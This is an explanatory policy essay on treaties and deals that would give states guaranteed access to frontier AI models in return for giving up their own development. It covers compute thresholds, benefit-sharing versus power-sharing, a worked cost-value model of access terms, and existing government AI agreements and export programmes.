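# Terms of guaranteed frontier AI access for states that give up developing their own

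## What would a state be promised in return for not building frontier AI?

An access guarantee is a binding promise that a state and its users can use specified AI models on specified terms. Several proposed international agreements on AI would offer something similar to states that stay out of the race to build the most capable models, or that accept limits on how they take part. The recipient state is the one that forgoes development and receives access. It deals with both the provider, which is the company that runs the model, and the home state, whose law governs the provider and which can restrict its exports.

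Few countries could be home states. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, counted mainly the United States and China as of January 2025, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to join them. The report raises the objection that sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI quickly anyway, and ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama 3.1 were by then available in most of the world. So a guarantee has to give a state something that ordinary customers lack, such as assurance that the service will continue. The US showed that customers lack this assurance when it cut off foreign access in June 2026.

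### Using a model that someone else holds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train it by running huge amounts of data through AI chips for months while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that make up the model. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference.

Most users never hold the weights. Their software sends a request through an application programming interface (API) to the provider's data centre, where the model generates a reply one token at a time (a token is a unit of text, often part of a word). The provider bills for the tokens that go in and come out. Since every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can log, filter, slow down or refuse it. Someone with a copy of the weights and enough chips, however, can run the model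 without asking anybody. Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone may download. Holders of weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on extra data to change what it knows or how it behaves.

### What the state would give up

A limit on the computation used in a training run is the easiest promise to check. Researchers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposed thresholds and found that they differed by a factor of ten thousand, from the 10^21 FLOP suggested by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil to the 10^25 suggested by the campaign group PauseAI. Under most of the proposals, developers who exceed the threshold face oversight. Some go further and reserve the largest training runs for a joint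 international laboratory, or ban them.

The hardware needed to cross these thresholds differs just as much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calculates that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. At that rate, the lowest threshold in the review takes about eighteen hours to reach and the highest takes twenty years. A university department could break a promise to stay below the lowest threshold in a weekend, while a state that promised to stay below the highest could still train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

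A fixed ceiling also becomes less restrictive over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a state could train a model under the same ceiling that would once have needed 27 times as much computation. Miotti and Wasil therefore propose that the parties review the threshold at least once a year. That is sensible arms control, but it means that others can tighten the terms after the recipient has closed its programme.

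The MIRI draft also defines "training run" to include fine-tuning, and under it nobody may put more than 10^23 FLOP of further training into a model that predates the agreement. A state that signed could find that it had limited its right to adapt the models it receives, as well as its right to build new ones.

A government might instead promise to have no national frontier laboratory. This promise is simple to announce but hard to define, because a private company on its territory could do the same work. The MIRI draft solves this by making each party responsible for every entity within its jurisdiction. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes another solution, in which existing national and private projects would eventually merge into a joint one led by the United States. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the joint project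 first, and perhaps later only to it. A state that had given up its laboratory would then have trouble restarting it.

The third kind of promise is not to help others. Article VIII of the MIRI draft forbids parties to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research, or to supply controlled chips for it. This matters most for countries that may never train a frontier model themselves but could help someone else train one. Belfield's examples include the Netherlands and Taiwan, which are part of the chip supply chain; Britain and Canada, which have researchers; and France and Scandinavia, which have cheap and plentiful electricity. Such countries could in principle pool these resources and build without the United States. Belfield calls that a second-best option of doubtful credibility, but says it might still give them some leverage over the terms.

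### Two bargains

Proposals to trade restraint for access take two forms. In one, the leading states keep developing frontier models, and the others abstain in return for access to them. In the other, all states, including the leaders, stop development, and the world shares the models that exist at that point.

If the leaders carry on, the frontier will keep moving, and a promise of access to "frontier AI" will not clearly cover next year's models unless the text defines the term. Meanwhile, the recipient's position weakens. State-of-the-art chips go out of date within years or even months, as Belfield points out, so a state that stops buying them loses the ability to re-enter the field. The home state grows stronger over the same period and more tempted to ignore the deal. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States might use AI benefits in diplomacy, argues that if other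 governments come to believe advanced AI will let the United States break its commitments with little consequence, they may refuse even agreements they would otherwise want, whether or not the belief is true.

The MIRI draft is the fullest version of the general halt. Scher and colleagues would ban new training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable. People could keep running existing models. The main inducement to join is access to chips. Members would move all clusters larger than sixteen H100-equivalents into declared facilities, where inspectors could confirm that operators were using them for inference or other permitted work. AI chip sales between members would carry a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. In a post about countries that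 refuse to join, MIRI sums up the offer as "access to supervised compute and safe applications". It adds that members could use the coalition's clusters for socially beneficial purposes, and that richer members would give poorer ones technical assistance and help with costs.

Under a halt, nobody is allowed to build a better model, so an open-weight model that would have been outdated after another year of development does not fall further behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released the weights of many of them, and the draft would leave people free to run those. A state with its own supervised chips could then run a decent model without depending on any provider's goodwill. To use the best closed models, it would still need an agreement with the companies that hold them.

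Two features of the draft should worry a prospective recipient. The Executive Council would at first consist of only the United States and China, each with a veto, so those two could change the rules for everyone else. The promise that existing models keep running is also based on the models of August 2025, which did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that more capable models would call for controls on inference as well as training, so the later such a treaty comes, the more its members may have to restrict the access they are offering.

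### What the proposals offer, and what they ask

The idea of access as an inducement appeared in July 2023 in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which sketched a Frontier AI Collaborative. This international public-private partnership would buy access from frontier developers, or pay them to develop suitable technology, and pass it on. It was modelled partly on Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine purchases for poor countries. Ho and colleagues thought the market would serve many societies badly because AI models might handle their languages poorly, prices might be too high, and companies might restrict API access to stop others from imitating their products. They added, "more speculatively", that membership could reward countries for joining a governance regime.

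*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) makes the exchange more explicit. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep non-members from undercutting them by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing. The benefits would compensate states for the burden of the other two commitments. They could include subsidised access to deployed frontier models, help with tailoring them to local needs, dedicated inference capacity, training and infrastructure, and cash. Recipients would take the lead in saying which of these they want. One reason O'Keefe gives for generosity is that some in the Global South feel the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) programmes to share the benefits of nuclear technology have fallen well short of what they promised.

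Belfield describes two separate offers. Under the first, a Secure Chips Agreement based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only states that meet international safeguards may import state-of-the-art AI chips. This offer does not include access to models. The second, a US-led partnership of allies and companies, does. Users in the participating countries might reach the partnership's model through a central API. Alternatively, if security were good enough, the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would fine-tune the model and serve it locally under monitoring. Belfield compares this to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. The United States would have the greatest access and would probably make the decisions after consulting the other partners.

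Most of these proposals ask states for less than giving up frontier AI development. Ho and colleagues would ask for stricter regulation or limits on military AI, and O'Keefe for domestic safety rules. Belfield would require chip importers to accept safeguards, but would then let them accumulate large amounts of computing power. Only the MIRI draft requires states to stop, and it requires this of every member. The bargain in which one state gives up frontier development in return for using another's models is therefore partly a composite, combining an obligation from one set of proposals with a benefit from another. *Sharing the AI Windfall* comes closest to proposing the full bargain, suggesting that the United States might share defensive AI models with competitors that credibly stop certain high-risk development.

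Governments can also pursue the same end without a treaty. The think tank CNAS (2025) advised Washington to support access to useful AI applications abroad to reduce demand for "sovereign frontier compute", meaning frontier-scale computing power under a state's own control. Under that approach, the other state has less reason to build frontier AI, but it makes no promise to refrain and receives no guarantee of access.

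Access may also be worth less than it sounds. Ho and colleagues warn that poorer societies face obstacles much deeper than a lack of access, including education, infrastructure and a shortage of local firms that could put a model to use. Dennis and colleagues add a political danger: a powerful state could use the benefits it shares to push a weaker one into policies against its interests. A country that has closed its own programme is more exposed to this pressure than one that has kept it.

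### Sharing benefits and sharing power

*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing, which matters for how much a recipient should ask for. Benefit-sharing leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, while power-sharing makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the giver. Money and monitored access to a model are normally benefit-sharing. Unmonitored access to the most powerful models is power-sharing, as is a real say in how the giver develops and uses them. The essay notes that the line is blurry, since a very large payment that nobody can take back starts to look like power.

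Its main claim is that a state asked to give up something significant, such as a serious domestic AI programme, may need a share of power in return. Suppose, for example, that the United States offered China access to extremely advanced AI if China stopped developing its own. China would have to consider that the United States might later break the agreement and keep full control of the technology, leaving China with little to show for its restraint. The promise of access would not protect China against this, because the United States could cut that access off.

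This argument is persuasive for a rival great power, but it rests on one imagined case and weakens as a state's AI programme gets smaller. A country with no realistic prospect of building a frontier model gives up little and might gladly accept monitored access. It is harder to say how far the argument applies to a middle power with one promising laboratory.

Power-sharing is hard to design because any benefit a recipient state can keep after the home state breaks the agreement is one it can also keep after breaking the agreement itself. O'Keefe warns against benefits that a state could keep after defecting, such as computing hardware and model weights. But those same assets would protect a recipient if the home state defected. API access doesn't give the recipient that protection, since the home state can cut it off, while a recipient with a copy of the weights and chips to run it could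 defect and still have the model.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests easing the problem by moving in small, reversible steps. China might at first halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated. China's security would then come from its own idle laboratory, and the United States could keep its model weights. However, China could also use the laboratory to break the agreement, and the laboratory would lose value each year as its chips aged and its staff found other work.

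### The parts of a guarantee

There are no reports of a state signing a treaty that gives up frontier AI development in return for access. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their own draft did not exist. An access guarantee would have to settle at least the following points, which the proposals address only in part.

| Part | What the text must settle | What the proposals suggest |
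|---|---|---|
| Who promises | The provider, the home state or a joint body | A public-private partnership that contracts with developers (Ho and colleagues) |
| Which models | The newest or older ones, general or narrow | Deployed frontier models (O'Keefe); perhaps models one to three generations old (*Sharing the AI Windfall*) |
| How much | A volume of tokens, or chips set aside | Dedicated inference capacity (O'Keefe) |
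| At what price | A subsidy, a cap or a comparison with other buyers | Subsidised access (O'Keefe); equitable pricing (Ho and colleagues) |
| Where | The provider's data centres or the recipient's territory | A central API, or weights held by licensed bodies in each country (Belfield) |
| For how long | A fixed term, or as long as the restraint lasts | Until development is safe, potentially decades (Scher and colleagues, of their whole agreement) |
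| With what remedy | What the recipient gets if access stops | Sanctions, or the loss of assets placed in escrow (*Sharing the AI Windfall*) |

The last row needs the most work. In O'Keefe's scheme, a member that breaks the rules risks expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. Expulsion would badly hurt a recipient but would hardly affect a home state whose own companies make the models. Escrow could deter the home state if someone outside its control held the assets and they were worth more to it than whatever it hoped to gain by cutting the recipient off.

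## How can a term's value to the state be compared with its cost to the provider?

A newer model and a domestic data centre are different kinds of benefit, so a state bargaining over both needs a common measure. The simplest is money per year, calculated separately for what the state gains from each term and what the provider loses by granting it.

### An invented state

A hypothetical state of 10 million people uses 100 trillion tokens a year. For every million tokens, the state pays $5 and gets work it values at $12, and the provider spends $2 to serve them.

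| | Per million tokens | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the state | $12 | $1,200 million |
| Price the state pays | $5 | $500 million |
| State's gain | $7 | $700 million |
| Provider's computing cost | $2 | $200 million |
| Provider's margin | $3 | $300 million |

Trading makes the two sides together $1 billion a year better off, and the price determines how they split that gain. Changing one of these figures while holding the rest fixed shows the effect of a term.

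The figures in the example are invented but plausible. China used about 15 million tokens per person in 2025, compared with 10 million in the example, based on the official total in CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026). Use has since grown quickly. Fortune (2026) reported a figure for China of 140 trillion tokens a day, or about 36 million per person a year.

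The $5 is an average over tokens with very different prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives that model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices, lists the same rates for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But software often sends the same text repeatedly, and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens to reread cached text. A customer whose tokens were 64% cached text, 30% new input and 6% output would pay an average of about $5 per million tokens, excluding the fee for storing the text.

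Anthropic's accounts are the best check on the $2 figure. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or $2.08 of revenue for each dollar of computing. The research firm Sacra puts the next quarter's ratio at 1.72. At those ratios, tokens that sell for $5 would need between $2.40 and $2.91 of computing. Sacra points out that the spending covers more than serving customers, so serving alone must cost less.

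The $12 is the least certain number. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a random sum between $1 and $500. They estimated that the average user would want $124.50 and the median user about $11. People who give up a tool also stop paying for it, so such answers measure value above the price, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* They therefore correspond to the $7 in the table, not the $12. If a third of the invented state's people valued AI as the Americans did, they would gain about $5 billion a year at the mean, or about $460 million at the median. The example's $700 million is near the bottom of that range, which seems about right for a country poorer than the United States, though nobody has run the survey in one.

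### What the state gains

The state's expected gain for a year is:

tokens used × (worth × quality − price) × chance that supply holds

Quality is 1 for the best model and lower for weaker ones. If a weaker model at the same price did three quarters as much useful work, a million tokens would be worth $9, and the state's yearly gain would fall from $700 million to $400 million. A one-quarter drop in quality would cut the gain by more than two fifths because the state would still pay the full price.

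This is the gain from using AI, not from having a guarantee. Without a guarantee, a state could still buy from the provider like any other customer or run an open-weight model. The value of the guarantee is the gain with it minus the gain from that fallback. The American survey doesn't measure this difference, because the researchers asked people to imagine losing every AI tool at once.

If the state can buy the same model at the same price without a guarantee, the fallback is also worth $700 million and the guarantee adds nothing. Dennis and colleagues support this redundancy objection with market evidence. By January 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's open-weight Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, API prices were falling, and the best free models were close to the frontier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add some further support. They found no significant difference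 in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so the typical user could probably swap one for another without much loss.

Dennis and colleagues see a gap in affordability. In early 2025, a million input tokens and a million output tokens on Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $18, about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. The same quantity on Claude Fable 5.2 costs $48 at list price, so the strongest models have not become cheap. But this gap is a case for a subsidy, because a right to buy at the market price doesn't help someone who can't afford it.

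A guarantee of access has value because the market may not stay open. Leicht's *Import Imperatives*, an essay on how middle powers should buy AI, argues that ordinary API customers usually cannot enforce the conditions of their access. It describes three dangers, in increasing order of severity. The provider may raise prices or quietly supply a worse model. It may limit supply, because the same chips can serve customers at home or train the next model. Or the exporter may cut the country off altogether. A country cannot stockpile AI output against a cutoff as it can oil, because it does not know in advance what it will need to ask.

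American AI providers already routinely refused service to some countries before the US cut-off of June 2026. Dennis and colleagues report that in January 2025 the three main American services all excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria, and that Anthropic also excluded Libya, Myanmar and Venezuela. Most of these countries are adversaries of the United States. A friendly state might reasonably think its own risk much smaller, but it would still need to quantify that risk.

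Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that ordinary supply stops for the whole year. Buying on the open market is then worth $630 million on average, and a guarantee that always held would be worth the remaining $70 million. If an open-weight model could recover $400 million of the loss, the guarantee would be worth $30 million. Without that model, a guarantee that failed in half of all cut-offs would be worth $35 million.

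A right to buy what is already on open sale is a kind of insurance that pays nothing in most years and up to $700 million in a bad one. A cautious state might give more than $70 million a year for it, since one large loss can do more harm than many small payments. The formula also leaves out the risk of dependence. Dennis and colleagues warn that a state which has planned around shared benefits may end up more vulnerable than before if the supplier withdraws them. A tax office that has replaced its clerks with a model can't rehire them in a week, so the loss from a cut-off could well exceed $700 million.

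### What the provider gives up

Computing is the easiest of the provider's costs to measure, but its size depends on how much warning the provider has. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's stock-market filing, which describes this computing as costing "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. This spending and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations turned a quarterly operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. A promise to serve whatever the state asks for, whenever it asks, could therefore cost well over $2 per million tokens. A volume agreed years ahead would cost less, and the provider would bear less risk if the state promised to pay for that volume whether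 or not it used it. Anthropic has the same kind of obligation to its own suppliers. Tully reports that it cannot cancel 70%, by value, of $630 billion in infrastructure contracts.

The next cost is the provider's lost sales to other customers. It loses sales only when its chips are all busy and it has to turn someone away to serve the state. Suppose the customers it turns away would have paid $8 per million tokens. The provider then earns a margin of $3 per million tokens from the state when it could have earned $6, and over a year the promise costs it $300 million, as much as its whole margin on the deal. Anthropic already sells a form of priority. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Anthropic's Fast mode produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price.

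The guarantee is hard to price because the state needs it most during a shortage, which is also when the provider loses most by keeping it. Dennis and colleagues expect something similar of governments, which may be least willing to share AI when it matters most strategically. An estimate based on an ordinary year will therefore understate both the value and the cost.

The third cost is added security risk. Wider access gives more people the chance to misuse a model, for instance to help make a biological weapon, and the harm could cross borders. The risk is higher if a term requires handing over the weights, which nobody can take back, than if the provider keeps control through an API. The provider would bear only part of the damage from a serious misuse, so the home state has reason to give this risk more weight than the provider does.

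Finally, a provider that promises a government a particular price or model is less free to change its products and prices. Leicht describes AI developers as young companies that still experiment with what they sell and what they charge. The sums involved are large. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. The cost rises with the length of the promise, since the company does not know what it will be selling in five years.

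### Which terms are worth trading

Compare a price cut with a protection against being cut off. Taking $1 off the price of a million tokens moves $100 million a year from the provider to the state. As long as the state uses the same amount, the two together are no better off. (If the lower price leads it to use more, there is some joint gain, because tasks worth $4 per million tokens are not worth buying at $5 but cost only $2 to serve.)

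Now suppose the protection is worth $70 million a year to the state and costs the provider $20 million. The state could agree to pay 40 cents more per million tokens, or $40 million a year. The state would then be $30 million a year better off, and the provider $20 million. The terms to look for first are those, like this one, that are worth much more to the state than they cost the provider. A state that bargains mainly for a discount may fail to get these terms.

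The provider's home state could pay the increase in price instead of the state receiving access. The home state wanted the restraint, while the provider bears most of the commercial cost of rewarding it, so the home state might fairly cover the provider's $20 million.

Some terms already have a market price. On its rate card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic charges 10% more for processing that stays inside the United States and half price for work sent in batches. In the example, a 10% surcharge for location would come to $50 million a year, and sending 30% of the work in batches would save $75 million. A state should not concede more than these list prices for the same terms in a treaty, at least while it can still buy them.

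### Critical uses and security

An average of $12 per million tokens can hide a few uses worth far more than the rest. Among the American users, the mean value was about eleven times the median, and 12% of respondents turned down even $500 for the month. Suppose 1% of the invented state's tokens go to emergency medicine and defending the power grid, and are worth $500 per million. That 1% accounts for $500 million of the $1.2 billion total, and the other 99% is worth only about $7 per million. Serving the critical 1% costs $2 million in computing. After paying for the tokens, a year's supply for those uses is worth $495 million to the state, but a negotiator using the average would value it at $7 million.

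Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that people might want more than twelve times as much money to give up AI for a year as for a month. Similarly, a state might cope with a month's interruption but not a year's, so estimating the value of a year's access by scaling up from short outages can give too low a figure.

Security gains are harder still to value, because a defensive model's value depends on what the attackers have. Leicht argues that hostile states and criminals will obtain near-frontier models, and that a country defending itself with weaker ones accepts a security deficit. If that is right, a small drop in quality could eliminate most of a model's value for cyber defence while barely affecting its value for translation. There is no market in which to observe this difference.

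Even without an estimate of what added security is worth to the state, a negotiator can calculate how much it would have to be worth to justify a term. If a term costs the provider $50 million a year and is worth $20 million to the state in everyday use, it makes sense only if the state values the added security at more than $30 million a year, or $3 per resident in a state of 10 million. The provider's home state can make a similar calculation for its own risk. If a term brings the recipient $100 million a year, the added danger outweighs that gain only if it is worse than a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster.

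## What have governments obtained in AI access deals so far?

Few of the AI agreements that governments have published contain terms a negotiator could value in this way. In most, a company promises to cooperate with a government. The United States went further in one recent deal by agreeing to authorise chip exports up to a stated limit, but the announcement includes no promise of access to models.

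### Memoranda with companies

Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed one of the earliest such agreements on 13 February 2025. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to explore how AI could help citizens find government information and services online. They also plan to continue joint research on the risks of AI systems and to look for ways to support start-ups and universities with Anthropic's technology. The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding" and leaves Britain's later purchasing decisions open. It names no model, quantity, price or end date.

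The memorandum seems to have been more useful as an introduction. Britain's technology department later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for the government website GOV.UK, starting with help for people looking for work. Anthropic describes the project as building on the memorandum, but the department selected the company separately. The contract for such a project would normally include the terms that matter most to a buyer, such as price and reliability.

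Kyle signed a second memorandum with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which OpenAI (2025) announced on 21 July. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (UK government, 2025) has the same disclaimer, but its aims are almost the opposite of a deal in which a state gives up frontier development. It supports Britain's goal of building "sovereign AI" and suggests that OpenAI might help strengthen the country's ability to train next-generation models as well as use them.

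The memorandum signed by Amodei and the industry minister Tim Ayres, which the Australian Government (2026) published on 1 April 2026, comes slightly closer to a promise of access. In it, Anthropic "intends to take steps" towards benefiting local industry and researchers through access to its infrastructure. It commits more firmly to aligning its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centres. The memorandum has no legal effect and gives Anthropic no advantage in procurement, grants or regulation. The lack of any such advantage helps Australia, because it can make the same arrangement with Anthropic's competitors, which the government says it is open to doing.

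School licences are closer to an ordinary purchase. In 2025 Estonia arranged with OpenAI to give secondary-school students ChatGPT Edu, its version for schools and universities, and Greece agreed to try it in some of its schools. Anthropic signed a three-year memorandum with Rwanda in February 2026 that covers health, education and government software developers. These deals suggest that companies will agree to supply a particular group of users or to work with a government for a fixed period, which is a much smaller promise than supplying a whole economy.

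### Agreements with the United States

The United States and Britain signed their Technology Prosperity Deal at Chequers on 18 September 2025. Its text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. On AI, the governments intend to run joint research programmes, give researchers access to computing power, and promote American and British exports of chips, data centres and models. Britain therefore appears more as a fellow exporter than as a customer. Neither government takes on a legal obligation or commits any money.

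The UK-US tech deal takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider economic agreement between the two countries. Talks restarted in February 2026, but Kirkwood (2026) reports in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the two sides still disagree about Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. Neither dispute is about the supply of AI, so a state that accepted a similar condition in an access guarantee could lose its models because of an unrelated disagreement about tax.

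Technology companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, but those plans are not secure either. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026), Microsoft has ended its contract for a planned supercomputer in Essex, a project threatened by delays in connecting to the power grid.

The exit clause would be more useful to a recipient state. Either government can leave by giving written notice, and if they cannot agree on an end date, the deal ends 180 days after the notice. Suppose a binding version required the supplier to keep serving a state for 180 days after giving notice. The invented state in the previous section gains $700 million a year from AI. If its supply would otherwise have stopped on the first day of a year, the clause would save about $345 million of that year's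 gain. With a 10% chance of such a cutoff each year, the clause would be worth about $35 million a year, or about $15 million if an open-weight model could recover $400 million of the annual loss.

The provider would keep earning its usual margin during those 180 days, so the clause might cost it little. The home state would give up more, because it could no longer stop supply immediately. It would probably ask for a national security exception, and the recipient should resist a broad one, since a government that cuts off a foreign customer is likely to cite security as its reason.

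The newest national agreement is also the most specific. On 23 November 2026, the US announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Partnership" with Qatar, using the Trump administration's name for AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce has agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. In return, Qatar accepts rules on physical security, remote access and customer identity checks.

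In this case, the home state itself has made a promise that specifies a number and a date. But the number is the most Commerce will permit, so Qatar still has to find a seller and pay. The announcement doesn't mention a minimum or explain what Qatar could do if Commerce refused a licence.

The deal gives Qatar the means to develop AI and, as announced, does not require it to refrain from doing so. At the Nvidia H100 speed used in the MIRI draft treaty, 100,000 chips working together could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours. That is the highest threshold Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, and newer chips would reach it sooner.

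Four days before the Qatar announcement, the United States showed how quickly it can change the terms for others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted US-based companies that meet reporting rules. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials. The rule took effect the day it was published, and the public then had 60 days to comment.

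The table compares the five agreements whose parties have published a text or an official summary. "None" means the full text has no such term, and "unknown" means Commerce's announcement of the Qatar deal does not specify the term.

| | UK–Anthropic | UK–OpenAI | UK–US | Australia–Anthropic | US–Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2025 | July 2025 | September 2025 | April 2026 | November 2026 |
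| Parties | Technology department and company | Technology department and company | Two governments | Industry department and company | Two governments |
| Main promise | Explore AI for public services | Explore public uses and infrastructure | Joint research and export promotion | Cooperate on safety, skills and research | Authorise chip exports |
| Quantity | None | None | None | None | Up to 300,000 chips |
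| Price | None | None | None | None | Tens of billions of dollars in total |
| Duration | None | None | Open-ended, with 180 days' notice by default | None | Through 2028 |
| Binding | No | No | No | No | Unknown |
| On breach | None | None | None | None | Unknown |
| Buyer forgoes development | No | No, supports British training | No, plans joint models | No | None announced |

### The American AI Exports Program

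The United States also has a standing scheme for selling AI abroad, the American AI Exports Program. President Trump created it in July 2025 through Executive Order 14320, partly to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Groups of companies put together packages, and US officials offer them to foreign buyers from a "menu".

Commerce published the rules in a Federal Register notice (2026). Each package must cover five layers: chips, cloud services and other infrastructure; data systems; AI models; security; and applications for fields such as health or farming. One American company, the anchor member, leads the group and deals with the government. American content should normally make up at least 51% of the value of the hardware, and Americans should normally own at least 51% of the company that holds the rights to the model. An American firm can also meet the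 ownership rule by adapting and supporting someone else's open-weight model, unless the model comes from a "country of concern" such as China.

These rules determine who may own the model but set no minimum capability for it. Salesforce's package, for example, combines its own xGen models with models from other developers (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). A buyer who wants a frontier model would have to require one in its own contract.

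Commerce accepted proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026 and received 78. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an analysis from a Berlin think tank, notes that officials said this was more than they had expected, while former Commerce officials told Politico it was far fewer than expected. In mid-November the department approved the first 33 groups under the scheme's new name, the American SI Exports Program. Some companies lead several groups, and the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) counted 19 anchor companies. A second route opened on 30 November for groups formed around a particular foreign deal, which need to supply only the layers that deal requires.

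US officials may help approved companies sell by introducing them to foreign governments, speeding up the review of their export licences and referring them to federal lenders. Under the notice, approval does not guarantee a licence, financing or a buyer for the package. Companies could also apply without naming a buyer. The 33 approvals are therefore offers to sell, and no foreign state has gained a right to anything through them.

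The money available is modest for a programme with worldwide aims. Most of it would probably come from the Development Finance Corporation, which invests in poorer countries, and the Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of American goods. In May 2026 the bank launched ExportAI, an initiative for exports approved under the programme, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the two agencies' combined authorised funding at about $305 billion over six years. That is less than half of what IFP expected the largest American cloud companies to invest in AI in 2026 alone, and the agencies must also use it to fund roads, power stations and mines.

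A loan could be the most valuable part of a package for a state that cannot otherwise afford the models. However, it does not lower the price, and the state could end up repaying a lender for a service it can no longer use.

### Advice to the exporter

The think tanks that have advised Washington on the programme mostly want the features that would worry a recipient. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) argues that markets alone will send too many exports to the most lucrative customers and too few to strategically important ones. It recommends concentrating on treaty allies and on undecided states in the Global South, using diplomacy and finance to establish American technology there before China can offer a credible alternative. The plan uses early access to win customers who will later find it hard to switch suppliers.

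The Institute for Progress would have the programme favour American-operated cloud services over chip sales, particularly in countries that are not close allies. Cloud services are quicker to set up, and they bring in regular income that depends on the customer's continued use of American infrastructure. The operator can also check who is using them and "revoke access if necessary". These are reasonable aims for the exporter, but revocation is the risk a state would want a guarantee against, so a treaty based on this model would have to specify when the operator may revoke access and who decides.

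Some of the institute's other proposals would help both sides. It suggests giving buyers tools to test American models, including for compliance with local law, without seeing the weights. A recipient could use these to check that it was getting the promised model. The institute also wants packages to match real demand. It cites a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced in May 2024. Construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly because too few customers wanted the capacity. The institute would judge the programme by how soon data centres open and how much people use them, rather than by the sums announced at signing. A treaty could use the same measures to define when the supplier has delivered.

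The institute warned that a sudden change in export controls could delay projects and add unexpected costs. It recommended Brazil and Indonesia as priority markets and saw a particular opportunity in Thailand. All three are among the countries for which the United States began requiring chip licences in November 2026. The Commerce Department both promotes and controls exports, so a state welcomed by one office can still face a new restriction from another.

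Critics of the programme doubt that it adds much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that companies might use the programme to get government help with sales they would have made anyway, which is the redundancy objection from the exporter's side.

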